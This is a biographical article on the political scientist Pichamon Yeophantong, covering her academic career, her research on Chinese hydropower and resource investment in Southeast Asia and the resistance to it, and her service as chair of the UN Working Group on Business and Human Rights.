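# Pichamon Yeophantong: academic career, research and work on the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights

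## Education and academic posts

Pichamon Yeophantong is a Thai political scientist and China specialist who has spent most of her academic career in Australia. She is an associate professor at Deakin University, where she studies Chinese foreign policy and the effects of Chinese investment in poorer countries. Outside universities, she is known mainly for her part-time role on the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights. She has been its Asia-Pacific member since 2022 and has also served as its chairperson.

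### The Guiding Principles and the Working Group

The Working Group promotes the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Working Group on Business & Human Rights* lists their three pillars: the state's duty to protect people from abuse by companies, the company's responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedy, through courts or other complaint procedures, for people whom a business has harmed. Companies are supposed to practise human rights due diligence, which means identifying the harm that their business causes or is linked to, acting to prevent it, and accounting for what they did. The Principles create no new legal obligations, but some governments have begun to make due diligence compulsory. At a 2023 meeting summarised by AICHR (2025), the Southeast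 Asian governments' human rights commission, Yeophantong said that a European directive then under negotiation would directly affect supply chains in the Asia-Pacific.

The Council set up the Working Group in 2011 as a panel of five independent experts. It renewed the mandate in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Working Group*. Members advise states and companies, visit countries and can take some complaints, as BIICL, a London law institute, explained when its former director joined. They also guide an annual forum, which lasts about three days, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Working Group on the issue of human rights and transnational corporations*. Governments and companies do not have to follow the members' advice.

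### Thammasat and the Australian National University

Yeophantong took a BA at Thammasat University in Bangkok as a King Bhumipol Scholar, then an MA and a PhD at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. At ANU she was a Hedley Bull Scholar and an inaugural China Institute Scholar, according to her Deakin University staff profile, *Pichamon Yeophantong*, which does not link either scholarship to a degree. She entered Thammasat at 13 and had her doctorate at 22, according to *Formula for a child prodigy*, Parisuth Sodsai's interview for the broadcaster SBS Thai.

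The profile gives no years for her degrees, and the ANU's repository leaves the date of her thesis blank. In October 2018 she won a prize open only to people under 30, so she turned 22 around late 2010 at the earliest. In 2012 she took up a fellowship at Oxford and Princeton. A doctorate in 2011 or 2012, or very soon after, would fit both her age and the fellowship.

Yeophantong's thesis is titled *The power of an idea: China, responsibility and global governance*. The repository entry names no degree, but she published an article on the same theme in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics* in 2013, which suggests that this was her doctoral thesis. She examined how China understands its responsibilities in the world and acts on them, focusing on natural disasters and rivers that cross borders. Much of the argument concerns what she called the "politics of responsibility", the contest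 over what responsibility means, who has to bear it and how they demonstrate it. The thesis is about a state, not mainly about companies, but the Guiding Principles also depend on how responsibility is divided between different actors, so her later move into that field seems less abrupt in light of the thesis.

### Oxford, Princeton and Singapore

She was a Global Leaders Fellow from 2012 to 2014, on a scheme that linked Oxford and Princeton. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Dr Pichamon Yeophantong* gives these dates and also lists her as a research associate of the programme, which is based at University College, Oxford. Her Princeton address, the Niehaus Center for Globalization and Governance, still appears on her later conference paper, *Civil Society Networks, Localised Resistance and Chinese Investment* (2015), which deals with local resistance to Chinese-backed resource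 schemes in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam. By then her interest had widened from how Beijing thinks about responsibility to what happens around particular projects in neighbouring countries.

Yeophantong then held an ASEAN-Canada Senior Fellowship at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The Global Economic Governance Programme lists it after her time at Oxford and Princeton but gives no date. The fellowship may well have led to her chapter on Chinese resource investment in Vietnam and Myanmar, the first in a volume that Nanyang's school of international studies published in April 2016 (RSIS, 2016). The chapter has almost the same title as her Oxford working paper from October 2015.

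She also held an inaugural Taiwan Fellowship, according to Advance, which gives awards to Australians and alumni of Australian universities for work with international reach. Deakin University also lists visiting professorships at the University of Zurich, National Taiwan University and Peking University, again without years.

### UNSW in Sydney and Canberra

Her first post at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) was as a lecturer in international relations and development in Sydney. By April 2019 she was a senior lecturer at UNSW Canberra, which teaches at the Australian Defence Force Academy, judging by the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Pichamon Yeophantong* (2019). E-International Relations' *Author profile* lists an article of hers from July 2019 but still gives her old post in Sydney.

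While at UNSW, Yeophantong received a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), which nearly every biography of her mentions. The DECRA is a competitive Australian Research Council fellowship that supports a researcher on a single project in the years after the doctorate. The council approved hers, worth A$357,773, on 10 November 2017, according to its *Making resource investment responsible in mainland southeast Asia* (2018). It funded a study of Chinese resource investment in Myanmar, Laos and Vietnam. The study was intended to produce new data on how mining and other extractive industries might benefit their host countries, and to inform policy and business conduct. Its stated purpose covered community rights, environmental justice and Australia's strategic interests as an investor in the region.

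According to Deakin University, Yeophantong reads, writes and speaks Mandarin, Japanese, French and Spanish, besides her native Thai. She also reads and speaks Lao, and reads German and Sanskrit. Vietnamese and Burmese are not on the university's list, so she presumably relied on interpreters or local colleagues for fieldwork in two of the project's three countries.

The council originally planned the project for 2018 to 2020, then moved the start to August 2018 and the end to February 2023. No reason appears in the grant record. The pandemic is a likely reason, since Australia barred most of its residents from leaving the country between March 2020 and November 2021. The army's seizure of power in Myanmar in February 2021 may also have contributed. Deakin University lists a further year of the same fellowship, from 28 November 2024 to 27 November 2025, worth A$109,979. This is probably unspent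 money transferred when she changed employers, since the project title is the same and the sum is a little under a third of the original award. If so, adding the two figures would count part of the grant twice.

As part of the fellowship, Yeophantong ran workshops on business and human rights for Chinese and Southeast Asian academics and practitioners, according to Advance.

### The Lab and the Project

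Yeophantong leads two research ventures, the Responsible Business Lab and the Environmental Justice and Human Rights Project, which both began before she moved to Deakin University. The university says her DECRA fellowship funds them, but this may no longer be true because the fellowship's listed term ended in November 2025.

Through the Lab she works with activists, policymakers and businesses in the Asia-Pacific, and Advance gives the Lab's aim as better governance and development through "evidence-based research". That aim is very broad, and her projects from the same period give a better idea of the work, although Advance does not say which of them belonged to the Lab. In one, she led a team in Indonesia that studied how COVID-19 had affected the construction industry and was to draft guidelines for the Ministry of Public Works and Housing on helping the affected workers and companies.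 In another, she was a chief investigator on preventing sexual harassment in Southeast Asian garment factories. The aid organisation CARE Australia funded the project, and Policy Forum's *Pichamon Yeophantong* dates her part in it to 2018.

The Global Economic Governance Programme places the Environmental Justice and Human Rights Project at the Australian Human Rights Centre and Policy Forum in her school at UNSW Canberra, but neither biography describes its activities. It presumably covers her work with environmental human rights defenders, people who take risks to oppose projects that damage their land or water. In 2020 she was working with the UN to map the dangers these defenders faced during the pandemic, according to UNSW's *On Campus with... Dr Pichamon Yeophantong*. She told the university that outsiders tend to see communities in these disputes only as victims, when they are usually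 the first to stand up for their rights: "They are on the frontline, fighting." She described much of her job as helping activists and policymakers understand each other, because they often express similar ideas in different ways.

### Two awards

In 2018 Australia's Council for the Humanities, Arts and Social Sciences gave her its Future Leader prize. The A$2,000 prize was for people under 30 who showed leadership in any of those fields, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2018). The OECD's *Pichamon Yeophantong* links the award to her work with local partners in support of women leaders and environmental defenders in Southeast Asia.

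Advance and UNSW, which was writing soon after the event, both call Yeophantong a finalist in the Emerging Leader category of the 2020 Advance Awards. Deakin University and the Institute for Regional Security's *Dr Pichamon Yeophantong* both say the awards named her a "human rights fighter", which readers could mistake for a win.

### Deakin University

Yeophantong is now an associate professor in the Centre for Future Defence and National Security at Deakin University. Pages that list her at UNSW are out of date.

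Early 2023 is the most likely date for Yeophantong's move from UNSW Canberra to Deakin University, but none of the biographies gives a date and the evidence is circumstantial. She was still at UNSW Canberra in 2020. In October 2021 the Australian Research Council (2021) still listed UNSW as the recipient of her DECRA, though this is weak evidence of where she was working, because a university can stay on a grant record for some time after the researcher has left. The Australian Department of Defence's *Deakin University academic partnership* (2021) announced in August 2021 that Deakin had won the contract to provide academic teaching at the Australian War College in Canberra from January 2023. The Institute for Regional Security describes her as working for "Deakin University at the Australian War College", and the UNSW term of her DECRA ended on 11 February 2023, a few weeks after Deakin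 began teaching there. She could have moved in 2022 or later than early 2023, but she had presumably arrived by November 2024, when Deakin's part of the fellowship began.

The War College teaches members of the Australian Defence Force, public servants and military students from other countries. Its two main courses are the Australian Command and Staff Course and the Defence Strategic Studies Course. Deakin University lists Yeophantong as a teacher of research capstone units on both, in which students complete a substantial piece of independent work near the end of their degree. One of her doctoral students is writing on how AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, affects South Asia, and another is studying misconduct in the Canadian military.

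Yeophantong specialises in human rights and river politics, but her expertise on China largely explains her post at a defence college. Deakin University's *Deakin Centre for Future Defence and National Security* studies Chinese foreign policy, as well as cyber conflict and peacekeeping in Asia. She had also spent several years at UNSW Canberra, so she was already familiar with military classrooms.

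Her title at the centre has probably changed. The OECD and the Institute for Regional Security both call her Head of Research as well as associate professor, but Deakin University's list of the centre's leaders includes neither her name nor that title. Her staff profile gives only "Associate Professor, DECRA".

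## Research on Chinese investment, the Mekong and environmental governance

Most of Yeophantong's research is about Chinese state companies that build dams, mines and pipelines in Southeast Asia, and how people who lose land or fish to these projects can respond. She published the core of this work between 2013 and 2017. She usually studies a few disputed projects, reconstructing each dispute from company statements, press reports, campaigners' documents and interviews, mainly with activists.

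This interest grew out of her work on the idea of responsibility. In *Governing the World* (2013), she examined how the "responsibility of power" relates to Chinese political thought, and argued that China was losing its aversion to taking the lead in world affairs. She had already argued in her thesis that local and foreign actors, as well as officials in Beijing, shape how people understand China's duties. The Mekong is a good place to test that argument because China controls the upper river and what it does there affects five other countries.

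### The Lancang dams

The Mekong rises in Qinghai and flows through Yunnan province, where it is called the Lancang, before it enters mainland Southeast Asia. More than 70 million people live in its basin. In a working paper for Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, *China and the Politics of Hydropower Development* (2013), Yeophantong studied the series of dams China was building in Yunnan. She used official speeches, Chinese press reports, hydrological studies and her own interviews in Beijing, Bangkok and Chiang Mai.

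The main builder of the dams was Hydrolancang, a subsidiary of China Huaneng Group, one of China's five big state power companies. The plans date from the 1970s, but the Chinese government sought no outside finance and gave them little publicity, so people downstream heard of them only in the mid-1990s, when the first dam was running or close to it. A Thai company was to provide 70% of the investment in the Jinghong dam and take its electricity, but the deal fell through.

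| Dam | Size | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Manwan | 1,500 MW | Construction from 1986, fully running in 1995 |
| Dachaoshan | 1,350 MW | Construction from 1996, complete in 2003 |
| Jinghong | 1,500 MW | Complete in 2008 |
| Xiaowan | 292 m high, reservoir of about 15 billion m³ | Last generator running in August 2010 |
| Nuozhadu | 261.5 m high, reservoir of over 20 billion m³ | Trial operation in September 2012 |
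| Mengsong | Not given | Cancelled in 2010 |

China originally planned eight dams. Yeophantong gives their expected total capacity as 15,600 MW, about 60% of the Three Gorges dam's. Xiaowan alone reportedly displaced more than 30,000 people. Xiaowan and Nuozhadu worried people downstream most because their reservoirs are large enough to alter the river's seasonal flow.

### Harm downstream

The dams' effect on sediment is easier to establish than their effect on fish. About half of the sediment that reaches the delta in Vietnam comes from the Lancang, and dams trap sediment. The Manwan reservoir lost as much storage capacity in three years as engineers had expected it to lose in 15. Fish catches had reportedly halved in parts of Cambodia and Thailand, but many other things affect fisheries, and Yeophantong reports the link to the dams as a belief held by communities rather than a finding.

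The effect on water levels was more disputed. When the river ran unusually low in 1993 and 1997, neighbouring countries blamed the Manwan dam, and China released water to raise the level. After another low season in 2004, the Mekong River Commission, through which Thailand, Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam coordinate their use of the river, wrote to Beijing asking for information. Villagers also blamed the dams for the 2008 floods, but the commission and Thai and Lao officials said the reservoirs then in use were too small to have caused them.

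Yeophantong accepts that most studies had found no major, systematic change in water levels, but cautions that China had not finished the dams and that changes in sediment and water quality can harm fish even if the level stays the same. She also points out that Chinese officials were making two claims that were hard to reconcile. They told people downstream that the dams would even out the river's flow, with about 40% more water in the dry season and 17% less in the wet season. They also said that the dams could have little effect because the Lancang supplies only 13.5% of the Mekong's flow.

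The two largest reservoirs, Xiaowan and Nuozhadu, later became central to the argument. In a discussion of the 2019–20 drought, the Stimson Center noted that they held most of the available water in the dam system, and suggested that the power companies' commercial preferences might have overridden any wish in Beijing to help the countries downstream.

### Shared responsibility

China has never joined the Mekong River Commission as a full member, so the 1995 Mekong Agreement does not oblige it to consult its neighbours, maintain minimum flows or answer for damage. From 2002 it shared wet-season data from two monitoring stations. It added dry-season data in 2010 but refused to share it in 2011, despite a drought.

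Even so, Yeophantong doesn't put all the blame on China. Governments downstream also wanted dams and had proposals for 11 on the lower river. American surveyors had promoted the same kind of development in the 1950s as a way to contain communism. In her view, the region's governments mostly agreed that the river should be developed and that some people would have to make sacrifices for it.

Her policy brief *China in the Mekong* (2013) recommends that China enforce its own rules on overseas investment, that companies assess social and environmental effects early and deal directly with affected communities, and that the Mekong governments publish project information and give the public a formal part in decisions. The proposals are sensible, but Yeophantong says little about why governments that had approved dams in private would adopt them.

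### When pressure changed a project

Villagers, Thai groups such as Living River Siam and foreign organisations such as International Rivers campaigned together against the Lancang dams. They held public seminars, published their own impact reports and took their case to the Thai press. In June 2009 the Save the Mekong coalition sent the Chinese and Mekong governments a petition with more than 11,000 signatures, mostly from subsistence farmers and fishermen.

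The following April, Vice-Foreign Minister Song Tao announced that China had cancelled the Mengsong dam, the last in the series. He also promised a reservoir at Ganlanba to smooth out sudden changes in water level and a US$30 million water intake at Nuozhadu to limit changes in temperature. Yeophantong takes this as a sign that the campaign had some effect, and notes that downstream engineers had suggested similar measures. But Song attributed the cancellation to an environmental assessment that predicted harm to migrating fish, and China went ahead with the largest dams. Overall, she judges that the activists are "still rarely successful in changing state behaviour".

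A related dispute gives her stronger evidence. In 2000 China, Myanmar, Laos and Thailand agreed to clear the Mekong for large cargo ships, and China pledged US$5 million. The first phase, from 2002 to 2004, involved blasting ten major rapids. In August 2002 erosion forced 113 households to leave the Lao village of Don Sawan, and independent reviewers found that the project's environmental assessment was badly flawed. In March 2003 residents of Chiang Rai, in northern Thailand, protested outside the Chinese embassy in Bangkok. Villagers also confronted Chinese surveyors three times, the third time boarding a survey ship and holding it for several hours.

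Thailand withdrew in April 2003, and China confirmed a year later that it had dropped plans to clear the rapids between Chiang Saen and Luang Prabang. Some analysts credit the Thai military, which feared that a faster river would shift the border with Laos. Yeophantong accepts that this mattered but argues that local resistance did too. Her evidence doesn't show how much weight the Thai cabinet gave each, and the military's objection could have been enough by itself. The plan later returned, and the Thai cabinet ended it in 2020.

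Saiyarod's *Retrofitting the Mekong* reached a partly similar conclusion from fieldwork with one small environmental group in northern Thailand. Some of the group's activism had pushed Chinese planners to respond to criticism. Yeophantong returned to the subject in *China's Lancang Dam Cascade and Transnational Activism in the Mekong Region* (2014), an *Asian Survey* article about the network of dam opponents that had formed across the region's borders.

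### Dams in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos

Her second working paper, *China, Corporate Responsibility and the Contentious Politics of Hydropower Development* (2013), is about Chinese companies building outside China. Yeophantong asks why state-owned companies would start talking about responsible business in countries that barely enforce their own laws. She argues that local groups were gaining influence by working with foreign NGOs and journalists, who could pressure a government or company. She interviewed activists in Yangon and northern Thailand in March and April 2013.

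Her best-known case is the Myitsone dam, on the Irrawaddy in Myanmar's Kachin State. China Power Investment Corporation was the main financier of the 6,000 MW project, which would have displaced at least ten villages. Kachin elders asked the military government to cancel it in 2007. In 2010 bombs at the site killed four Chinese workers, and the Kachin Independence Organisation, an armed movement, later warned Beijing that the dam could lead to civil war.

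Exile groups in Thailand publicly shamed CPI and the government, while EcoDev, an environmental group inside Myanmar, quietly lobbied officials. Both presented the Irrawaddy as part of the nation's history, which helped the campaign spread beyond Kachin State. Aung San Suu Kyi published an appeal to save the river in August 2011. The next month President Thein Sein suspended work on the dam for the rest of his term.

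So the campaign stopped CPI through Myanmar's government. In *Asymmetric Bargaining between Myanmar and China in the Myitsone Dam Controversy*, Chan (2017) focuses on that government's difficult choice between disappointing its own public and compensating the Chinese developer for breaking the contract. Chan dates civil society's opposition to the political opening of 2011, whereas Yeophantong traces it back to at least 2007. The two accounts are compatible if the earlier objections failed because a military government could ignore them. In that case, the political opening probably mattered at least as much as the campaigners' tactics. The fighting around the site probably also hurt the project.

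CPI had not insured the dam project against political risk, an omission Yeophantong also discussed in *China's Hydropower Expansion and Influence over Environmental Governance in Mainland Southeast Asia* (2016). The suspension outlasted Thein Sein's term. A 2018 IGC policy brief put the investment at US$3.6 billion and described the dam's future as still unclear. Dialogue Earth has since reported on apparent Chinese efforts to revive it.

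China Southern Power Grid agreed in 2006 to study two dams in Cambodia, Sambor on the Mekong and Stung Cheay Areng in the Cardamom forest. The Stung Cheay Areng dam would have flooded nine villages with more than 1,500 people, most of them Indigenous. Campaigners wrote to the company's president, and villagers in another province resisted a third scheme. In September 2011 the company withdrew from all its proposed dams in the country, saying it understood residents' concerns.

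Yeophantong treats this as a fairly direct case of public pressure changing a company's conduct, though she notes other influences. The company had begun preparing to list shares on the Shanghai exchange, which has rules on social responsibility, and an official at a Chinese state bank had publicly criticised Chinese firms' behaviour abroad. In a later paper she called the Areng dam commercially unprofitable, so the company may also have had a financial reason to leave. Its withdrawal didn't end the projects, because another state company, China Guodian, took them over. Sambor's prospects changed only in 2020, when Cambodia announced that it would build no dams on the main river for ten years.

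Her Lao case, the 120 MW Nam Ngum 5 dam, involved much less protest, which she partly attributes to the country's restrictive government. The builder, Sinohydro, asked the World Bank Group's political-risk insurer for a guarantee, which meant outside checks on resettlement and safety. It also worked with a Beijing NGO, the Global Environmental Institute, on aid to affected villagers. After International Rivers and other groups called for an environmental policy, Sinohydro met with International Rivers and released a company-wide framework in 2011. But the insurer never backed the dam, and there is little detailed information about the village programmes, so the case is stronger evidence that company policy changed than that villagers fared better.

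### Mines and pipelines

Yeophantong extended the argument to extractive industries in *Civil Regulation and Chinese Resource Investment in Myanmar and Vietnam* (2015) and later pursued the subject with her DECRA. She uses "civil regulation" to mean the public's regulation of how companies behave. She distinguishes soft accountability, where a company must explain itself, from hard accountability, where it faces sanctions or must pay compensation or repair the damage.

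In Vietnam the dispute was over bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which the government planned to mine in the Central Highlands. The Chinese state company Chalco was helping to build two processing plants. A small Vietnamese NGO, CODE, visited the area in July 2007 and published its findings in the press. The plans became a national controversy in the second half of 2008. In January 2009 General Vo Nguyen Giap, a war hero, wrote an open letter against the mines, and the dispute widened to include fears about national security. An online petition gathered 2,746 signatures.

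Vietnam's leaders responded by holding a scientific conference and promising to limit the mining and assess its environmental effects properly. They also arrested bloggers, and Chalco kept its construction contracts. Yeophantong shows that fear of China did much to keep the public interested, and that activists used the government's own language of national interest, which made them harder to dismiss. That was clever, but it also makes the case harder to interpret, because a government that gives way to nationalist anger has not necessarily become more willing to listen to villagers.

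The second case is the pair of oil and gas pipelines that China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC) and its partners built from Myanmar's west coast to Yunnan. Neither the companies nor the government consulted affected communities first. In 2012, 130 NGOs from more than 20 countries joined a day of action against the project, and in April 2013 about 400 people, mostly fishermen, marched to CNPC's office on Maday Island. They wanted the project suspended and adequate compensation paid for confiscated land. A court later jailed ten activists for three months for protesting without a permit.

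The pipelines still went into operation. CNPC began a public relations campaign and spent about US$20 million on schools, health care and disaster relief. Yeophantong considers this a notable change for a company more used to dealing with governments than with villages. By her own distinction, though, it was mostly soft accountability, because building schools doesn't settle claims for lost land. Some of the spending also predates the 2013 marches, and she suggests that the Myitsone suspension had already made CNPC more concerned about its reputation.

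She discusses the Letpadaung copper mine in Myanmar more briefly. The project displaced farming families in 26 villages, and in November 2012 police injured more than a hundred protesters. Aung San Suu Kyi, whose support had helped the opposition to Myitsone, led the commission that allowed the mine to continue. Carnegie Endowment (2022) later used the same mine to study how Chinese companies adapt to local groups, and noted that Chinese businesses have sometimes tried, to some degree, to address concerns about their projects.

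### Communities, defenders and women

In all these cases Yeophantong presents affected people as political actors with their own tactics. They collect evidence, choose allies and frame problems so that others will care about them. Some of their tactics are risky. One organisation told her that it sometimes paid officials and company informants for information, and a group in Chiang Rai had an informant who sneaked documents out of a Chinese company. In a later article, *River activism, policy entrepreneurship and transboundary water disputes in Asia* (2017), she applied the same approach to the Mekong, Nu-Salween and Brahmaputra rivers, and argued that activists played an important and sometimes leading part in shaping the disputes.

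Her practical work with environmental defenders follows from this view, since the people who gather the evidence often risk arrest. UNSW also mentions her work to help women take part in water governance in Southeast Asia. She writes little about women as a group in her working papers on the Mekong, so her publications show less of this work than of her research on companies. She has also advised the Australian Water Partnership and Oxfam Asia, according to Deakin University.

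### How far companies change

Yeophantong also worked with Cristelle Maurin on China's rules for its companies abroad. In *Going global responsibly?*, published in *Pacific Affairs* in 2013, they traced how Beijing came to promote social responsibility and sustainable investment, and asked whether its policies had influenced Chinese companies in Africa and the Mekong region. In a memo on the article, they linked the changes within China to growing international pressure to make investors' obligations match their rights. They took the subject further in *China and the Regulation of Outbound Investment* (2016).

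In February 2013 two Chinese ministries issued environmental guidelines for overseas investment, which drew on the Global Environmental Institute's recommendations. CPI and China Southern Power Grid had also joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business. But Yeophantong warned that the Compact had only weak means of making members comply. One of her interviewees in Yangon also recalled a Chinese vice-minister admitting that the government found it hard to enforce rules on state-owned companies like CPI.

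Other researchers are more doubtful about what campaigns can achieve. In *Transnational political economic structures*, Young and Ear (2021) argue that movements failed to stop dams on the lower Mekong's main stream mainly because of political and economic structures that cross borders. If they are right, better tactics and more foreign allies will often not be enough. Yeophantong had already conceded part of this in 2013, when she wrote that Myitsone and the Cambodian withdrawal would probably remain exceptions. She returned to the question in a 2020 article, *China and the Accountability Politics of Hydropower Development*, whose subtitle is a question about how effective the region's cross-border campaign networks are (Exaly, *List of Publications by Year*, 2024). She also argues that civil regulation cannot replace enforcement by governments.

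According to *The interplay of activists and dam developers*, a study of Myitsone and another dam in Myanmar, scholars of anti-dam campaigns usually look only at the campaigners and leave out the companies. This criticism applies to much of Yeophantong's early work. For the 2013 paper on corporate responsibility, she interviewed mostly activists and relied on public statements and press reports for the companies' side. She can show that companies changed what they said after a campaign, but she has less evidence of why.

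Views of the dams also differ by country. *China's dam builders*, a comparison of Cambodia and Vietnam, found that the dams were associated with economic growth in Cambodia but seen as a threat in Vietnam, so a regional campaign can't assume that everyone downstream wants the same thing. Liao and Freeman (2025) treat local resistance as one factor in Chinese dam-building, along with trial and error, outside shocks and competition between powers, which seems a fair assessment of its importance.

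The Pak Beng dam in Laos is a more recent example. Thai communities and NGOs sued Thai organisations over the project. In January 2018 its Chinese developer, China Datang, opened talks with the communities and NGOs because it was worried about the lawsuits, according to Dialogue Earth. The project was stalled at the time because Thailand had no plans to buy the electricity, but Thailand's state power company agreed to buy it in 2023.

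## Appointment to the UN Working Group and two periods as chair

The Human Rights Council appointed Yeophantong to the Working Group's Asia-Pacific seat on 1 April 2022. Members are unpaid and do the work alongside their ordinary jobs.

### How the Council chose her

Each of the UN's five regional groups has one seat on the Working Group. When a seat falls vacant, the UN calls for applications from that region and publishes the candidates' names. A Consultative Group of diplomats then draws up a shortlist for the Council's president, who consults governments and proposes one person for the Council to approve. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Margaret Jungk resigns from UN Working Group* has a timeline of the early stages of this process for another seat.

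In 2022 the Consultative Group consisted of diplomats from South Africa, Malaysia, El Salvador and Canada, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Agenda and annotations* (2022). They had to propose candidates for 11 posts, including the Asia-Pacific seat. Federico Villegas of Argentina, the Council's president, announced the appointments at the close of the 49th session. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts 11 Resolutions* lists another Thai among the appointees, Angkhana Neelapaijit, who took the Asia-Pacific seat on the working group on enforced disappearances.

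Neither the agenda nor the announcement names Yeophantong's competitors, but the process can be selective. In 2026, 65 people applied to become the Council's expert on human rights defenders and five were shortlisted, according to the GQUAL Campaign's *Analysis of Mandate Holders Appointed during the 61st Session of the HRC* (2026). That post was open to every region, so Yeophantong probably had fewer competitors.

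The president's consultations also affect who is appointed. The UN Human Rights Council's *Letter from the HRC President with the list of candidates* (2026) describes talks held mainly through the regional groups' coordinators, after which the president could propose names for only 15 of 17 posts. The Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 53rd session of the Human Rights Council* explains that the president and the Consultative Group failed to agree on four appointments in 2023, so the president postponed them to the next session. Governments therefore have considerable influence over who becomes an independent expert, but members don't represent their government or region once in office.

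Yeophantong succeeded the legal scholar Surya Deva, who had also chaired the Working Group. *Achieving SDGs by Respecting Human Rights* (2019), Deva's slides from a talk in Bangkok, lists him as chair. Yeophantong's term ends in March 2028. The Council limits thematic experts to two three-year terms, and The Conclave's *UN appoints Olawuyi into Business, Human Rights working group* likewise describes a "six-year mandate" for Damilola Olawuyi, a Nigerian lawyer who joined a few months after her.

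### When she was chair

The members take turns as chair, and the handovers are frequent.

| Known dates | Chair |
|---|---|
| From 1 July 2022 | Fernanda Hopenhaym |
| In office on 26 June 2023, until 30 June 2023 | Pichamon Yeophantong |
| From 1 July 2023 | Damilola Olawuyi |
| From 1 January 2024 | Robert McCorquodale |
| In office in June 2025 | Lyra Jakulevičienė |
| In office on 20 and 24 October 2025 | Pichamon Yeophantong |
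| In office in June 2026 | Damilola Olawuyi |

Yeophantong became vice-chair on 1 July 2022, three months after her appointment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Her first period as chair began at some point in the following year. It ended when Olawuyi took over from his "Asia-Pacific counterpart" on 1 July, according to TheNigeriaLawyer's *Olawuyi Emerges Chair of United Nations Working Group*. The article is undated, but the year appears to have been 2023, because the article mentions a prize he had won earlier that year and a United Nations (2023) list of speakers names him as chair that October.

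She was vice-chair again in December 2024. Her second period as chair began after Jakulevičienė appeared as chair in June 2025 and no later than 20 October that year. It had ended by June 2026, when UN Web TV's *14th Meeting* (2026) shows Olawuyi introducing the group's reports to the Council.

The known handover dates suggest more exactly when Yeophantong was chair. They all fell on 1 January or 1 July, and Olawuyi's period in 2023 lasted six months. McCorquodale took over on 1 January 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and was still chair on 26 June, which is consistent with a six-month period. If six months was the usual length, Yeophantong was chair from January to June 2023 and from July to December 2025, about one year in total.

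In August 2026 her Deakin University profile still listed her as chair. This was almost certainly out of date, since Olawuyi had been in the role two months earlier. She could have begun a third period on 1 July, but that would be strange so soon after her second, with four other members available. An OECD speaker biography also lists her as chairperson, which may well have been correct when she wrote or supplied it. Such biographies are useful evidence that she was chair, but they don't reliably show when.

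### What the chair does

The chair speaks for the group and presents its work. On 26 June 2023, Yeophantong's presentation to the Council included a report on capacity-building, three country reports and updates on two forums, according to the Geneva Centre's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the issue of human rights* (2023). The chair also represents the group at regional meetings, as she did at AICHR's meeting that year.

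After the chair introduces the reports, governments respond. When Olawuyi introduced the reports in June 2026, Serbia spoke first as the country concerned, and more than 40 speakers followed. The chair can explain and defend the group's recommendations but cannot require governments to accept them.

The Working Group's reports are the work of all five members, not the chair alone. They carry the group's name, and because the chair changes so often, a chair may present work that the group largely completed under someone else. On 24 October 2025 Yeophantong delivered a speech as chair, presenting a report on migrant workers to the UN General Assembly. She called them "the backbone of vital industries" in the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *UN experts call on States and businesses to step up protection* (2025). The Permanent Mission of Thailand to the United Nations (2025) blurred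 the distinction between chair and group when it thanked her for "her valuable report", then discussed the Working Group's recommendations.

Four days earlier she had spoken in Geneva at the opening of a session of negotiations among states on a legally binding treaty on business and human rights. The session ran until 24 October, the day of her General Assembly presentation. The Working Group's chair had no vote on the session's report or conclusions, which states were discussing in private consultations in Geneva that morning, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Day 5* (2025).

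### The dispute over a treaty

On 26 June 2014, three years after endorsing the Guiding Principles, the Council created a separate body of states to draft the treaty. Its name is similar to the Working Group's, but governments negotiate the text. The UN Human Rights Council's *Draft report on the 10th session* (2024) names an Ecuadorian diplomat, Marcelo Vázquez Bermúdez, as its chair.

The dispute is about whether companies will reliably respect human rights if no international law requires states to hold them liable. The Guiding Principles don't give any court the power to hear a case. Their supporters value them because governments and companies already use them, but critics think this use has not changed company behaviour enough.

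Yeophantong told the session that a treaty was still vital for corporate accountability because laws were developing unevenly between regions and some were going backwards. She also said that the treaty had to remain tied to the Guiding Principles, and called for "cooperation grounded in solidarity", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Day 1* (2025).

At the previous session, in December 2024, a speaker had already urged that the treaty complement the Guiding Principles and offered the Working Group's support. Yeophantong's remarks also fit her research, in which she had argued that public pressure can't replace enforcement by governments. But she was speaking as chair, so her remarks are better evidence of the group's position than of her personal views.

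Business groups also wanted the treaty to follow the Guiding Principles, but for different reasons. The International Chamber of Commerce called for closer alignment and objected that the draft covered all businesses, not only multinationals. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the Principles also apply to all businesses. The chamber may still have a practical point, since legal liability would cost a small company more than the Principles do, but closer alignment would not resolve that concern.

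Another business association, USCIB (2026), objects to criminal liability and to provisions for "piercing of the corporate veil", which would let courts look past a subsidiary to the company or people behind it. It argues that a treaty would discourage investment in developing countries and conflict with the existing framework. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Business voices in the UN BHR Treaty* identifies USCIB, the International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organisation of Employers as the main voices of business in the talks, but the views of individual companies are harder to know.

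The case for a treaty is most persuasive when the harm crosses borders. Global Policy Forum's *From the Limbu v Dyson case to global rule-making* describes 24 migrant workers who sued companies in the Dyson Group, alleging abduction, forced labour and exploitative working conditions. Legal experts presented the case at treaty consultations in April 2026 to show how hard it is to get justice for abuse in a supply chain. A company's promise to respect human rights is of little use to such workers unless a court will hear them and can obtain the evidence.

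Campaigners therefore care strongly about some fairly technical provisions. On the first afternoon of the October session, states discussed articles on mutual legal assistance, where one country helps another with a case, and on wider international cooperation. Colombia stressed their importance for justice. Japan, Saudi Arabia and Britain wanted cooperation to depend on each country's own legal system. The employers' organisation and USCIB said the articles could cause economic harm and should either match the Guiding Principles fully or be removed. NGOs warned that victims would find it harder to obtain remedy if states could choose whether to share information.

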